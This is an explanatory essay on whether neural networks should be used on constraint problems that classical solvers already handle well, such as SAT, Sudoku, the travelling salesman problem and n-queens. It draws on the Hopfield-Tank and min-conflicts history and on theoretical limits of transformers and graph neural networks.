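# Should neural networks be used on problems that classical algorithms already solve well?

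## The problems, the classical algorithms and the question in dispute

Solving a constraint problem means finding values for a set of variables that satisfy every rule, or that give the best possible score under the rules. In Sudoku, for example, the variables are the 81 squares, the values are the digits 1 to 9, and no digit may appear twice in a row, column or 3×3 box. Timetabling, delivery routing and much of chip verification have the same form. A single case of a problem, such as one Sudoku grid or one map of delivery stops, is called an instance.

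Programmers have been writing classical solvers for these problems for about seventy years. A classical solver is a program whose steps people designed for the problem, with no trained network in it, and many are extremely good. Researchers still train neural networks on the same problems, often on the ones where the classical solver is fastest and best understood. Whether that is sensible depends on in what sense the problem counts as solved and what the network is meant to do, two questions that are easy to confuse.

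### In what sense a problem is solved

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes on an instance of size n is at most a constant times some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that have such an algorithm. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem or proved that none exists.

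Some constraint problems are in P, so they are solved in the mathematical sense that an algorithm provably answers every instance in polynomial time. Satisfiability, or SAT, is the problem of seteach variable in a list of clauses, such as "a or not-b or c", to true or false so that every clause is true. It is NP-hard when clauses can have three entries (3-SAT) but in P when they have at most two (2-SAT). In 2-SAT, the clause "a or b" means that if a is false then b is true, and if b is false then a is true. A program can represent each of these implications as an arrow. The formula has no solution exactly when the arrows lead from some variable to its negation and back again, which the program can check in time proportional to the length of the formula.

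Two other kinds of SAT are just as easy to solve. In Horn-SAT, each clause has at most one un-negated variable, so a solver can start with every variable false and switch to true only those that some clause forces. In XOR-SAT, each clause fixes whether an odd or even number of its variables are true, so the problem is a system of linear equations that Gaussian elimination can solve. Finding the shortest path between two points on a map is easy too. Each of these problems has a fast complete solver, which always finds a solution if one exists and otherwise proves that none does, so a neural network cannot be more accurate.

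9×9 Sudoku, the size newspapers usually print, is solved in a weaker sense, because the ease depends on the grid being small. Sudoku on grids of arbitrary size is NP-hard, but this describes how the work grows with grid size and doesn't rule out fast solutions at a fixed size. According to *Solving hard Sudokus really quickly*, an explainer on search algorithms, simple trial and error on a laptop solves the hardest 9×9 grids in minutes, two elementary deduction rules cut that to seconds, and better-designed programs need milliseconds. The unsophisticated programs already take an enormous amount of time on the harder 16×16 and 25×25 puzzles.

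For some NP-hard problems, heuristics (methods that usually find good solutions but don't guarantee them) come very close to the optimum in practice. The best example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of stops. In December 2024 Keld Helsgaun, a computer scientist at Roskilde University, received a table of walking times between 81,998 bars in South Korea. Within an hour his heuristic program LKH had found a tour of 15,399,990 seconds, 0.09% longer than the best possible. A day later he had merged 47 LKH tours into one of 15,386,177 seconds, which was optimal. The whole computation, including the proof of optimality, took three months and about 44 years of processor time, according to the University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation*. For two instances that still have no proven optimum, with 33,708 and 71,009 cities, the best tours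 listed in the university's *Status of National TSP Instances* are within 0.031% and 0.024% of a proven lower bound on tour length.

The University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* quotes the Washington Post as saying that a laptop would need 1,000 years to solve the travelling salesman problem for 22 cities. That would be true only of a program that checks every route one by one, which no serious solver does. Similarly, the maximum independent set problem, which involves finding the largest set of nodes in a graph with no two joined by an edge, is NP-hard in general, but heuristics do very well on many of the graphs people test. Even where classical algorithms do this well, a network might reach the same quality sooner or do better on some particular family of instances.

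In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which changed the theory of SAT but not the practice. The hypothesis held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on n variables, for some constant c above zero. The new algorithm needs roughly 2^(O(n log log n / √log n)) steps, which grows more slowly but is still far from polynomial. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Lance Fortnow points out that it gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider worked out from the algorithm's parameters that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, a size no computer's memory can hold.

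### How the classical methods work

Constraint propagation means using the rules to remove values that can no longer be part of any solution. Norvig (2006), in *Solving Every Sudoku Puzzle*, needs only two forms of it. If a square has one possible digit left, remove that digit from every other square in its row, column and box. If a row, column or box has only one place left for a digit, put the digit there. A later and longer essay by Norvig, *Solving Every Sudoku Puzzle Quickly*, has a 4×4 grid small enough to do by hand, with the digits 1 to 4 and 2×2 boxes:

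```
. . | . 4
4 . | 3 .
----+----
. 4 | . .
. 2 | 4 1
```

The bottom row already has 2, 4 and 1, so its first square is 3. The square above it shares a box with 4, 2 and 3, so it is 1. The first column now lacks only a 2, which goes in the top left corner. In the second row, the second square shares its row with 4 and 3 and its column with 2, so it is 1, and the last square is 2. The remaining squares can be deduced the same way, and the completed rows are 2314, 4132, 1423 and 3241. There are 262,144 ways to fill the nine empty squares, and the first deduction rules out three quarters of them.

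A program could instead have begun by guessing the digit in the top left corner, where only 4 is ruled out at the start. If it guesses 1, no digit fits in the square diagonally below, which then has a 1 in its box, a 2 in its column and a 3 and a 4 in its row. The program then backtracks, which means that it erases the 1, along with anything that followed from it, and tries 2.

Hard 9×9 Sudoku grids need both propagation and search. On one that Norvig works through, propagation stalls with 61 squares open and about 4.6 × 10³⁸ combinations left. One of those squares can hold only 6 or 9. Trying 9 leads to a contradiction, which eliminates half the combinations, and the whole grid takes only 25 such trials. Guessing at the square with the fewest candidates helps because a guess between two digits is wrong half the time, while a guess among seven is wrong six times in seven. The search is complete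 because it eventually reaches every possibility it has not excluded.

Norvig's program, a page or so of Python, averaged 0.04 seconds on 95 hard grids and never took more than 0.18. Specialist programs are far faster. *Nerd Sniped*, a programmer's account of building one, gives average times for plain backtracking with no propagation and for three of the fastest solvers of the day:

| Grids | Plain backtracking | Three fast solvers |
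| --- | --- | --- |
| Kaggle data set, about 35 clues per grid | 2.8 µs | 0.7–1.7 µs |
| About 49,000 grids with 17 clues | 527,905 µs | 2.6–3.4 µs |
| 376 grids from a players' list of the hardest | 20,083 µs | 138–157 µs |

The left-hand column shows that the same naive program is either excellent or hopeless depending on which grids someone picks. Any claim that a new method "solves Sudoku" depends on the choice of grids in the same way.

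A solver that is fast on average can also be very slow on rare grids. Among a million random grids, Norvig found one that took his solver 189 seconds, though it had more than one solution and so was not a proper Sudoku. When the solver tried digits in random order, it took under 0.02 seconds on the same grid in 27 of 30 runs and about 190 seconds in the other three. A complete solver is guaranteed to reach an answer eventually, but the time it takes can depend on chance.

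When instances are too large for complete search, people use greedy construction or local search. Greedy construction builds a solution one piece at a time, takes whatever looks best at each step, and never revises a choice. For the travelling salesman, this can mean always going to the nearest unvisited stop. For an independent set, it can mean taking the node with the fewest neighbours, deleting it and its neighbours from the graph, and repeating. Greedy methods are very fast, but their solutions are often mediocre. *Machine Learning for Combinatorial Optimization* (Bengio, Lodi and Prouvost, 2018) remarks that the nearest-stop rule performs poorly. The stops it skips early on must still be visited at the end, when they are far away.

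Local search starts from a complete but flawed solution and improves it through small changes. On a tour, the standard small change is 2-opt, which cuts two links, reconnects the pieces the other way round, and keeps the result if it is shorter. LKH makes more elaborate exchanges of the same sort and saves time by considering only a short list of promising links. For SAT, a small change might flip one variable in a clause that is currently false. A search can get stuck where no small change helps, even though a much better solution exists elsewhere, so practical programs add random restarts or occasional moves that make the solution worse. Local search also cannot prove that an instance has no solution.

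### What a neural network adds

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes an instance as a list of numbers and passes it through layers, each of which multiplies its input by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function. Training changes the weights a little at a time to reduce an error measured on example instances. The error can be the distance from a known solution, or it can come from a score such as tour length, which doesn't require solving the examples first. Reinforcement learning usually works the second way.

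Training gives a neural network good average performance on instances like the training ones. Instances of a different size, difficulty or type are out of distribution, and Bengio and colleagues expect algorithms that rely on a trained network to fail on instances too far from its training data. They also point out that classical algorithms do not work equally well on every kind of instance.

Two designs are common in work on constraint problems. One is the graph neural network, in which each node of a graph repeatedly updates its state from its neighbours' states. If each variable and each rule has its own node, and each rule is linked to the variables it involves, information travels along the same paths as in constraint propagation. The same weights work on a graph of any size, but after ten rounds a node's state can depend only on nodes at most ten links away. The other design is the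 recurrent-depth network, which applies the same layers many times to refine its answer. The hope is that it can solve harder instances by running for longer, as a backtracking search does. There are theoretical limits on what either design can compute. Language models, which are large networks trained to predict text, are also relevant, mostly because they can write code.

### The jobs a network can have

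The most ambitious job for a neural network is to replace the solver and produce the solution itself, which makes it a learned solver. Early learned solvers built a tour one stop at a time, and *Large Language Models as End-to-end Combinatorial Optimization Solvers* (2025) uses language models to produce solutions directly. For this job, "sensible" means that the network should beat the best classical solver in quality, time or energy on instances somebody cares about. One disadvantage is that such a network guarantees neither a valid solution nor an optimal one, as *Learning a Generic Value-Selection Heuristic Inside a Constraint Programming Solver* (2023) notes. A three-line check can catch a wrong Sudoku grid, but no such check can establish that a tour is the shortest.

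More modestly, a network can guide a classical solver, for instance by choosing which variable it should branch on next. This is a combined system, in which the network does part of the work and the solver does the rest. If the solver is complete, bad guidance slows it down but doesn't make its answer wrong. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a network that picks which extra inequalities to add to an optimisation problem. Every inequality on offer is valid, so a poor pick only causes delay. The network is worth using if it reduces total running time, including its own.

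A classical solver needs a formal statement of the problem, and sometimes none exists yet. A grid may exist only as a photograph, or the rules only as past examples or a description in an email. A neural network can then supply the formal statement. *Formalize, Don't Optimize* (2026) tests language models on a version of this task by having them translate problem descriptions into input for a standard constraint solver. Because the solver still does the solving, the network should be judged on whether its translation is faithful, not on its speed compared with the solver's. A solver can return a perfect solution to the wrong problem, so the paper counts answers provided separately from answers that are correct.

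A language model can also write the algorithm. In FunSearch, a system from 2024, a language model proposes heuristic programs, a scoring function ranks them, and the model builds on the better ones in the next round. The final program is ordinary code, so the language model is needed only at the design stage. The program still has to outperform the algorithms people had already written. *Behavior and Representation in Open-Weight Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization* (2025) cites later experiments by Sim and colleagues in which several simple classical heuristics outperformed FunSearch's.

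Finally, the network may be only an object of study. A researcher who trains one on Sudoku may have no interest in the completed grids and want to know whether networks can learn to reason in many steps. A solved problem suits this purpose because instances are easy to generate, their difficulty is adjustable, and a program can check every answer. The work is sensible if the findings apply beyond networks trained on Sudoku.

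The common objection that a classical solver takes only microseconds is nearly decisive against a network meant to replace the solver on 9×9 Sudoku grids. It has some force against a network that guides or writes a solver, because there may be little time left to save. It doesn't apply to a network that reads the grid from a photograph or one built to be studied.

### The case for and the case against

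Defenders can point out that nobody needs to solve every instance of a problem. Bengio and colleagues imagine a delivery company in Montreal, with most of its customers downtown and most of its streets on a grid. The company cares only about its own routes. Describing what makes those routes special would be tedious, and it is unclear how a programmer would use the description, but a network can learn the pattern from past deliveries. There is some evidence that specialising helps. In *How Good Is Neural Combinatorial Optimization?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that on small, randomly generated travelling salesman instances, learned solvers matched the solution quality of traditional ones with at most a tenth of the time and energy. The practice also looks less odd given the cases where the rules or data are too messy for a classical solver to start on, and the value of a test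 bed where every mistake is visible.

Critics can cite the same study. Liu and colleagues found that the learned solvers did worse than traditional ones in nearly every other respect, including solution quality at all problem sizes. The learned solvers' performance also fell more sharply than that of tuned traditional solvers when the test instances differed from the training ones. Liu and colleagues also criticized the baselines, the existing methods used for comparison with a new one. In many papers on learned routing, researchers had compared their networks with Google's OR-Tools, which performs far worse than the best routing solvers, or had left the classical program on its default settings while the network adapted to a training set.

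The other complaint is about understanding, and better benchmarks would not address it. The arrow diagram for 2-SAT shows why the problem is easy, and it comes with a proof that covers every instance. A network that gets 99% of 2-SAT instances right provides no such explanation and does not indicate which instances it gets wrong. On this view, training a network on a problem that people already understand yields a success rate in place of an explanation, and a researcher who does it to learn something more general still has to show that the lesson applies elsewhere.

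## A completed case: Hopfield networks and the min-conflicts heuristic, 1985 to 1996

Researchers had a version of this argument between 1985 and the mid-1990s. A neural network for the travelling salesman problem caused great excitement but turned out to work badly. A related network, built to schedule the Hubble Space Telescope, worked well, but the people who studied it found that a very simple ordinary program could do the same job. The designers of both networks derived the connection weights from the rules of the problem rather than training the networks on solved examples, so the episode is an imperfect guide to learned solvers.

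### A network for the travelling salesman

John Hopfield of Caltech had designed a network whose units all feed into one another. Each unit adds up weighted signals from the others and turns the sum into an output between 0 and 1. If the weight between any two units is the same in both directions, the network's changes keep lowering a quantity called the energy until the network settles into a steady state at a local minimum. In *"Neural" Computation of Decisions in Optimization Problems*, Hopfield and Tank (1985) applied the network to optimisation by choosing weights that gave good solutions low energy, then letting it settle.

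For a tour of n cities they used an n × n grid of units, with a row for each city and a column for each position in the tour. This grid stands for the tour that starts at C, goes on to A, E, B and D, and returns to C:

```
     1  2  3  4  5
A    0  1  0  0  0
B    0  0  0  1  0
C    1  0  0  0  0
D    0  0  0  0  1
E    0  0  1  0  0
```

Write V(X,i) for the output of the unit that puts city X in position i, and d(X,Y) for the distance between two cities. The energy is then

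```
E =  A/2 × sum of V(X,i)·V(X,j)       over cities X, positions i ≠ j
  +  B/2 × sum of V(X,i)·V(Y,i)       over positions i, cities X ≠ Y
  +  C/2 × (sum of all V(X,i) − n)²
  +  D/2 × sum of d(X,Y)·V(X,i)·[V(Y,i+1) + V(Y,i−1)]
```

Once every unit is fully on or off, the A term is zero if no city has two positions, the B term is zero if no position has two cities, and the C term is zero if exactly n units are on. Only a valid tour makes all three zero. The D term adds up the distances between cities in neighbouring positions, so for a valid tour it equals D times the tour's length.

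Hopfield and Tank wanted to show that a circuit of simple analogue units could settle on a good answer almost at once, as the brain seems to in perception. They chose the travelling salesman problem as a hard, well-understood illustration, and were not trying to outdo existing programs for it. They simulated the circuit on a digital computer because they did not have one.

Hopfield and Tank ran the ten-city simulation from 20 slightly different random starts. Sixteen runs ended in valid tours, and about half of the 20 found one of the two shortest of the 181,440 possible tours. With 30 cities, which required 900 units, the results were less consistent. The best known tour, of length 4.26, came from the Lin–Kernighan heuristic, a 1973 local search and the ancestor of LKH. The network commonly found tours shorter than 7 and occasionally shorter than 6. When they gradually sharpened the units'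 response during the run, it found a tour of length 5.07, 19% longer than the best known.

Hopfield and Tank considered this result very good because random tours averaged 12.5 and only a tiny fraction of all tours are shorter than 7. But almost every tour through 30 cities is far longer than the shortest one, so beating nearly all of them is a weak test. The ten-city problem is also a weak test because a computer can check all 181,440 tours, which is how Hopfield and Tank knew which was shortest.

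### Why others could not repeat the results

Wilson and Pawley (1988), in *On the stability of the Travelling Salesman Problem algorithm*, tried to scale the method up to problems of practical size and failed. Kate Smith (1999) gives their numbers in a review of the field, *Neural Networks for Combinatorial Optimization*. Wilson and Pawley began with 64 cities and found no settings that produced a valid tour. They then went back to Hopfield and Tank's ten-city problem and used the published settings. Of 100 runs, 15 gave valid tours, 45 froze in invalid states and 40 had not settled after 1,000 iterations. The valid tours were only slightly better than random ones. On other sets of ten cities that they generated, 8% of runs gave valid tours.

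Wilson and Pawley concluded that Hopfield and Tank had been "very fortunate in the limited number of TSP simulations they attempted". But lucky starting points are not a plausible explanation, because if the true success rate were 15%, the chance of 16 or more valid tours in 20 runs would be about two in ten billion. The two teams probably ran the simulation differently. Smith notes that Hopfield and Tank had not described how they simulated the equations or when they stopped a run. Kahng also tried the published settings on random ten-city problems in *Traveling Salesman Heuristics and Embedding Dimension in the Hopfield Model*, and about 85% of his attempts failed.

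The underlying trouble is that the four terms compete, and a little arithmetic shows how. Hopfield and Tank set A, B and D to about 500 and C to 200. They also replaced n in the C term with 15, to adjust the units' resting level. The signal that drives a unit is then

```
  200 × (15 − number of units on)
− 500 × (other units on in its row)
− 500 × (other units on in its column)
− 500 × (distances to the cities in the positions before and after)
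```

and the unit goes on if this is positive and off if it is negative. Suppose city P occupies positions 3 and 4, city Q is missing, and the other eight cities have one position each. Ten units are on, so every unit starts with 1,000. P's two units each lose 500 because they share a row. The distance from P to itself is zero, so each loses only 500 times one further distance, and stays on if that distance is below 1 (the whole map is a square with sides of 1). A unit for Q would lose 500 for sharing a column, plus 500 times the distances from Q to the two cities on either side. If Q is so far out that those two distances always total more than 1, all its units stay off. The network has settled on a "tour" that visits P twice and Q never.

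Wilson and Pawley often saw this failure, with one city visited twice in succession. They tried to discourage it by giving each city a distance from itself, but this and their other changes helped little. Lowering D makes valid tours more likely but longer, a trade-off that Hopfield and Tank had already noticed. According to Smith, Hegde and colleagues mapped the settings that gave valid tours and found that the region narrowed with each increase in the number of cities. They also found that guaranteeing valid tours required D to shrink towards zero relative to C, which Kahng confirmed experimentally. At D = 0, the distances have no effect and the tours are random.

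### Repairs, and the argument about the benchmark

One researcher, Szu, defended the approach with a version whose units were strictly on or off. As Kahng read Szu's results, only 9.1% of the ten-city runs gave valid tours, and those tours were long. Kahng had more success with a variant that made it easier for nearby cities to be neighbours in the tour. It gave valid tours on almost 92% of inputs, and these were better than the tours Hopfield and Tank had reported. The idea of favouring nearby cities came from Hopfield and Tank's paper, and LKH relies on it too.

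Researchers at Cambridge found a more thorough repair. In a valid tour, every row and column of the grid adds up to 1, and the states with that property form a flat surface in the space of all possible states. If the network has to stay on that surface, a single penalty can replace the three that competed with tour length. Aiyer, Niranjan and Fallside (1990) analysed the network in these geometric terms in *A theoretical investigation into the performance of the Hopfield model*, and Aiyer and Fallside (1991) extended the analysis to a much larger class of problems. By 1999 Smith regarded the problem of invalid answers as essentially solved.

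*Limitations of neural networks for solving traveling salesman problems* (1995) observes that researchers had learned to avoid invalid solutions but were less sure how good the valid ones were. In *Neural Techniques for Combinatorial Optimization with Applications* (1998), Smith, Palaniswami and Krishnamoorthy concede that Hopfield networks were unlikely to match traditional methods except on problems that use straight-line distances on a map. On those problems, other methods inspired by neural networks did better. Durbin and Willshaw's elastic net (1987), which stretches a ring of points until it passes through every city, found the best known tour of Hopfield and Tank's 30 cities.

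In *An argument for abandoning the travelling salesman problem as a neural-network benchmark* (1996), Kate Smith argued that researchers were unfairly judging Hopfield networks as a general optimisation method by how well they solved the travelling salesman problem. Her reason was that the problem also has a linear formulation. In Hopfield and Tank's grid, the length of a tour depends on products of two outputs, such as "X in position 3" times "Y in position 4". A programmer can instead give each possible link between two cities its own variable, which is 1 if the tour uses that link and 0 if not. The length is then a weighted sum of these variables, and the classical solvers that prove tours optimal take full advantage of this. Comparing Hopfield networks with these solvers therefore tests the formulation as well as the method.

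Losing at the travelling salesman problem does not show that a Hopfield network would lose at everything. But someone planning a tour shouldn't care which formulation the better program uses, and anyone who rejects this benchmark still needs to show that the networks win on another. Smith's review lists some wins. For example, a relative of the Hopfield network divided graphs into two parts up to 50 times faster than simulated annealing, a standard form of local search, with no loss of quality. Smith also admits that many researchers had not compared their networks with the best alternative, a complaint Liu and colleagues repeated in 2022.

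Some of the problems she lists already had exact classical algorithms, including linear assignment, which means matching N people to N tasks at the lowest total cost. Researchers kept building networks for it because they expected special hardware to make the networks very fast. Until that hardware existed, they had to simulate the networks on ordinary computers, which was slow. Smith remarks that hardware research in turn depended on the simulations succeeding.

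### The Hubble network

The Hubble Space Telescope needed a schedule for 10,000 to 30,000 observations a year, under constraints that included power, stray light and the telescope's orbit. By one estimate, the first scheduling program would have taken over three weeks to schedule one week of observations. Hans-Martin Adorf and Mark Johnston built a neural network to search for schedules instead. It became the core of SPIKE, a system that assigned about a year's worth of exposures to time segments of several days each.

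In *Learning in Stochastic Neural Networks for Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, Johnston and Adorf describe the Guarded Discrete Stochastic network, or GDS. Each variable has a row of units, one for each possible value, and an inhibitory link joins any two units whose values are incompatible. An ordinary Hopfield network built this way often settled with some variables without a value, so Johnston and Adorf gave each row an extra unit, called a guard. When every unit in the row is off, the guard sends a signal strong enough to switch one on. At each step, the program picks a row at random and flips the unit whose state is most inconsistent with its input. The guards make the connections asymmetric, so the network may never settle, in which case users could stop it and start again.

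Adorf and Johnston also tried the network on the n-queens problem, which is to place n queens on an n × n chessboard so that no two share a row, column or diagonal. Known patterns give solutions for large boards directly, but researchers used the problem to test general search methods. In one well-known study, backtracking solved boards of up to 96 queens but found no solution for 97 in a reasonable time. The GDS network solved 1,024 queens in under 12 minutes with 1,196 flips, only 172 more than the minimum for placing that many queens on an empty board.

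The "learning" in the title of Johnston and Adorf's paper is closer to constraint propagation than to modern training. After a short run, the program derives further incompatibilities implied by the stated ones and adds them to the network. On random problems with 30 variables, three rounds of this process reduced the typical number of flips from 115 to about 45.

### The heuristic inside the network

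Steven Minton, a researcher at NASA's Ames Research Center, Johnston and several colleagues wanted to know why the network did so much better than backtracking. *Minimizing Conflicts* (1992) describes their two hypotheses. The first was that the network benefited from searching in no fixed order. Backtracking explores one region thoroughly before it moves to the next, which wastes time if the solutions are clustered somewhere else. Minton's group tested this hypothesis with a program that places queens at random and starts again whenever it fails. The program beat simple backtracking but did far worse than the network, so randomness could not be the main reason.

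Their second hypothesis was that the network's choices were based on better information. A backtracking program can use only the positions of the queens it has placed so far, while the network uses a whole board, including its mistakes. Flipping the unit whose state is most inconsistent with its signal amounts to giving a variable the value that breaks the fewest rules. Minton and colleagues formulated this as the min-conflicts heuristic, which chooses a variable that is in conflict and gives it the value that conflicts with the fewest other variables, breaking ties at random.

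It is easy to run by hand on a 4 × 4 board. Each queen keeps to its own row, and the starting position has two pairs of queens attacking each other:

```
. . Q .
. . Q .
. Q . .
. . . Q
```

The queens in rows 1 and 2 share a column, and those in rows 2 and 3 share a diagonal. For the chosen queen, count how many others would attack it in each column:

| Queen chosen | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Move |
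| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Row 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | from column 3 to 1 |
| Row 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | from column 2 to 4 |
| Row 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | from column 4 to 2 |

Columns 2 and 4 tie for the second move, and the heuristic picks 4 at random. The move doesn't reduce the number of conflicts, but it replaces a conflict between rows 2 and 3 with one between rows 3 and 4, which the last move can fix. The queens finish in columns 3, 1, 4 and 2, and none attacks another.

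Minton and colleagues ran this procedure 100 times at each board size. Each run began with a greedy pass that put each new queen where it clashed with the fewest queens already on the board. The table gives the average number of moves, counting each backtrack or repair as one move. Where some runs hit the limit of 100 moves per queen, the percentage that finished is in brackets.

| Queens | Plain backtracking | Backtracking, most constrained row first | Min-conflicts |
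| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 53.8 | 17.4 | 57.0 |
| 100 | 4,473 (70%) | 687 (96%) | 55.6 |
| 1,000 | 88,650 (13%) | 22,150 (81%) | 48.8 |
| 1,000,000 | too slow to run | too slow to run | 48.3 |

The new method has no advantage on ten queens, but it solved the problem for a million queens in less than four minutes on a workstation of the time, and an optimised version took under a minute and a half. Much of this speed came from the greedy first pass, which left an average of only about 13 queens in conflict on the million-queen board. From a random start, the number of repairs grew in proportion to the size of the board. The number of flips the network needed had grown in the same way because it started from an empty board. When Minton and colleagues gave the network the greedy start, it did about as well as their program, which is good evidence that they had found why the network worked.

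Further evidence is that the two methods failed on the same kinds of problem. When the task was to colour a graph with three colours so that no two linked nodes matched, both did well if the graph had many links. If it had few, both got stuck, and their success rates fell roughly exponentially as the graph grew. On those graphs, both were clearly beaten by a simple backtracking method Brélaz had published years earlier, which colours the node with the fewest remaining options first. Min-conflicts is also inherently ill-suited to some problems. In *A Heuristic Repair Method for Constraint-Satisfaction and Scheduling Problems*, Minton, Johnston and colleagues give the example of a student's four-year timetable whose only error is a first-year course that isn't offered that year. If later courses depend on it, fixing that one conflict means rebuilding most of the plan, so the number of conflicts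 gives little guidance.

Min-conflicts scheduled the Hubble Space Telescope as effectively as the network on representative test data. It needed much less memory and ran about ten times faster, though part of the speedup came from a change of programming language. SPIKE's developers replaced the network with min-conflicts.

### Whether the network was necessary

This case supports critics of neural solvers. Minton and colleagues found that the network's effectiveness had "little to do with its connectionist implementation", that is, with its being a neural network. The units and links only made a simple procedure slower and limited the size of the boards it could handle. Researchers might also have found the procedure without the network, since two other fast methods for n-queens appeared independently at about the same time. One was a repair method much like min-conflicts, and the other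 was a form of backtracking.

Still, those two methods worked only for queens, while min-conflicts applies to constraint problems in general, and artificial intelligence courses still teach it. Minton and colleagues found it by asking why a particular network worked. It probably helped that n-queens was already solved. Other researchers had tested so many search methods on it that solving 1,024 queens was clearly a surprising result, and the problem was simple enough to test one explanation at a time.

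The GDS network was unusually easy to analyse, however. Each unit stood for one queen on one square, and each inhibitory link stood for a rule that Johnston and Adorf had built in. In a trained network, nobody has chosen the weights or labelled the units, so researchers who now try to extract methods from such networks have to work out what the parts represent before they can ask why the network works.

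## What theory says networks can compute and learn

Whether a trained network can do a classical solver's job depends on three separate conditions. Some setting of the weights must make the network carry out the algorithm, training must find that setting, and someone must be able to supply the examples that training needs. A network may be able to represent an algorithm perfectly and still have almost no chance of learning it.

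### Depth

Most of the theory about representation concerns the transformer, the network behind today's language models. A transformer reads its input as a sequence of tokens (words or symbols). In each layer, every position takes a weighted average of the information at other positions and passes the result through a small network. All positions do this at the same time, which makes transformers fast to train. But a step that uses the result of another step must happen in a later layer, so a transformer with 32 layers performs 32 rounds of computation however long its input is.

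Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, made this limit exact by comparing transformers with circuits. A circuit is a network of gates that each compute a simple function of earlier gates' outputs, and its depth is the longest chain of gates from input to output. TC⁰ is the class of yes-or-no problems that circuits can solve with a depth that stays constant as the input grows, a polynomial number of gates, and gates that can check whether at least k of their inputs are 1. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰ if its numbers have at most about log n bits for an input of n tokens. A constant-depth circuit can average n such numbers, so it can reproduce a layer, and a circuit that reproduces a fixed number of layers also has constant depth. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to far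 higher precision than any real network uses.

Horn-SAT is a problem that this probably rules out. Given the clauses "a", "if a then b" and "if b then c", the classical solver makes a true, then b, then c. A simple chain like this has shortcuts, but clauses with several conditions, such as "if a and b then c", can link chains in ways that nobody knows how to shorten. Horn-SAT is also P-complete, meaning that a very simple program can translate any problem in P into it. If one fixed-depth transformer solved Horn-SAT at every size, TC⁰ and P would be the same class, and a constant number of parallel rounds would be enough for every problem with a polynomial-time algorithm. Few theorists believe this, but *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) notes that nobody has disproved it.

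One way around the limit is to repeat some layers more often on longer inputs, as a recurrent-depth network does. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, showed that about log₂ n repetitions are enough to tell whether a path leads from one node of an n-node graph to another. Their network doesn't follow the path link by link. It keeps a table of all pairs of nodes and doubles the length of path it covers each time:

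```
B0(i,j)    is true if i = j or an arrow leads from i to j
B(t+1)(i,j) is true if some node k has Bt(i,k) and Bt(k,j)
```

Ten repetitions are enough for a graph with 1,024 nodes. With a few extra layers, the network could use the same table to solve 2-SAT, which can also be solved by following directed edges in a graph.

By this method, an ordinary transformer with 32 layers could handle graphs of up to 128 nodes, and one with 80 layers could handle 2.1 billion. But for a graph of n nodes, the construction also needs n³ blank tokens as working space, which is about two million tokens for 128 nodes and about 10²⁸ for 2.1 billion, so the 80-layer result is purely theoretical. A classical program finds the path by following each arrow at most once.

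Horn-SAT needs more than log n repetitions of the network's layers unless P equals NC, the class of problems that parallel computers can solve in a number of rounds polynomial in log n. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) proves that a transformer with blank tokens can solve exactly the problems in NC when it repeats its layers a number of times polynomial in log n. The known method for solving Horn-SAT takes a number of steps that grows roughly with the number of variables. The network can repeat its layers that often, or it can use chain of thought, which means writing intermediate results as tokens and reading them back, and one token for each forced variable would be enough.

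*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) proves that with polynomially many written steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) shows that a transformer that repeats its layers m times, with m blank tokens, can reproduce m written steps. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves, without unproven assumptions, that for any r above the input length, raising the limit from r steps to r^1.01 lets transformers solve new problems.

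So the depth limit can be removed, but doing so takes a lot of computation. For each forced variable, the transformer makes a full pass through all its layers, while a classical solver needs only a few machine instructions. These results also show only that suitable weights exist. *Looped Transformers* (Le, Doan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the weights in such proofs may depend on the number of repetitions, so a trained network is not guaranteed to do better if it runs for longer.

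### Locality

Graph neural networks also have limited reach, because after R rounds each node has received information only from nodes within R links. Gamarnik (2023), in *Barriers for the performance of graph neural networks*, worked out what this limit means for finding large independent sets. He was commenting on a dispute about a two-layer network that critics said did worse than a greedy algorithm.

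Gamarnik considered random graphs in which each node is linked to d others. When d is large, the largest independent set contains about 2·log(d)/d of the nodes. The greedy algorithm finds a set half that size. In 2023 nobody knew a polynomial-time algorithm that did better by any fixed percentage.

The explanation is in how the large sets overlap. Take any two independent sets with more than about 85% of the maximum size. If d is large enough, they almost certainly have either a lot of nodes in common or few, and never an intermediate number. This is the overlap gap, and it leads to a contradiction for any network of fixed depth that reliably finds such large sets:

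1. Almost every node in these graphs has surroundings that look the same, so the network needs a random number at each node to tell them apart. Run it with one list of random numbers and then with a fresh list. The two sets it finds will have little in common.
2. Now change the first list into the second one number at a time, running the network after each change. A change can affect only nodes within R links, so the set changes by a few nodes at most.
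3. The overlap with the original set therefore falls from 100% to a low value in tiny steps. Somewhere on the way it must be intermediate, which the gap forbids.

Rahman and Virág later lowered the 85% to 50% by comparing many sets at once. So in the limit of large d, no graph neural network of fixed depth can beat the greedy algorithm on these graphs, regardless of its width, update rule or training. The depth can be a thousand layers, or depend on d, as long as it doesn't grow with n.

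The proof relies only on the networks being local, so it applies equally to classical local algorithms. It shows that a fixed-depth network can at best match a greedy program here. It doesn't apply to networks whose depth grows with the graph, or to all problems. For example, the problem of dividing a random graph into two groups with as many links as possible between them probably has no gap, and a classical message-passing algorithm gets close to the optimum.

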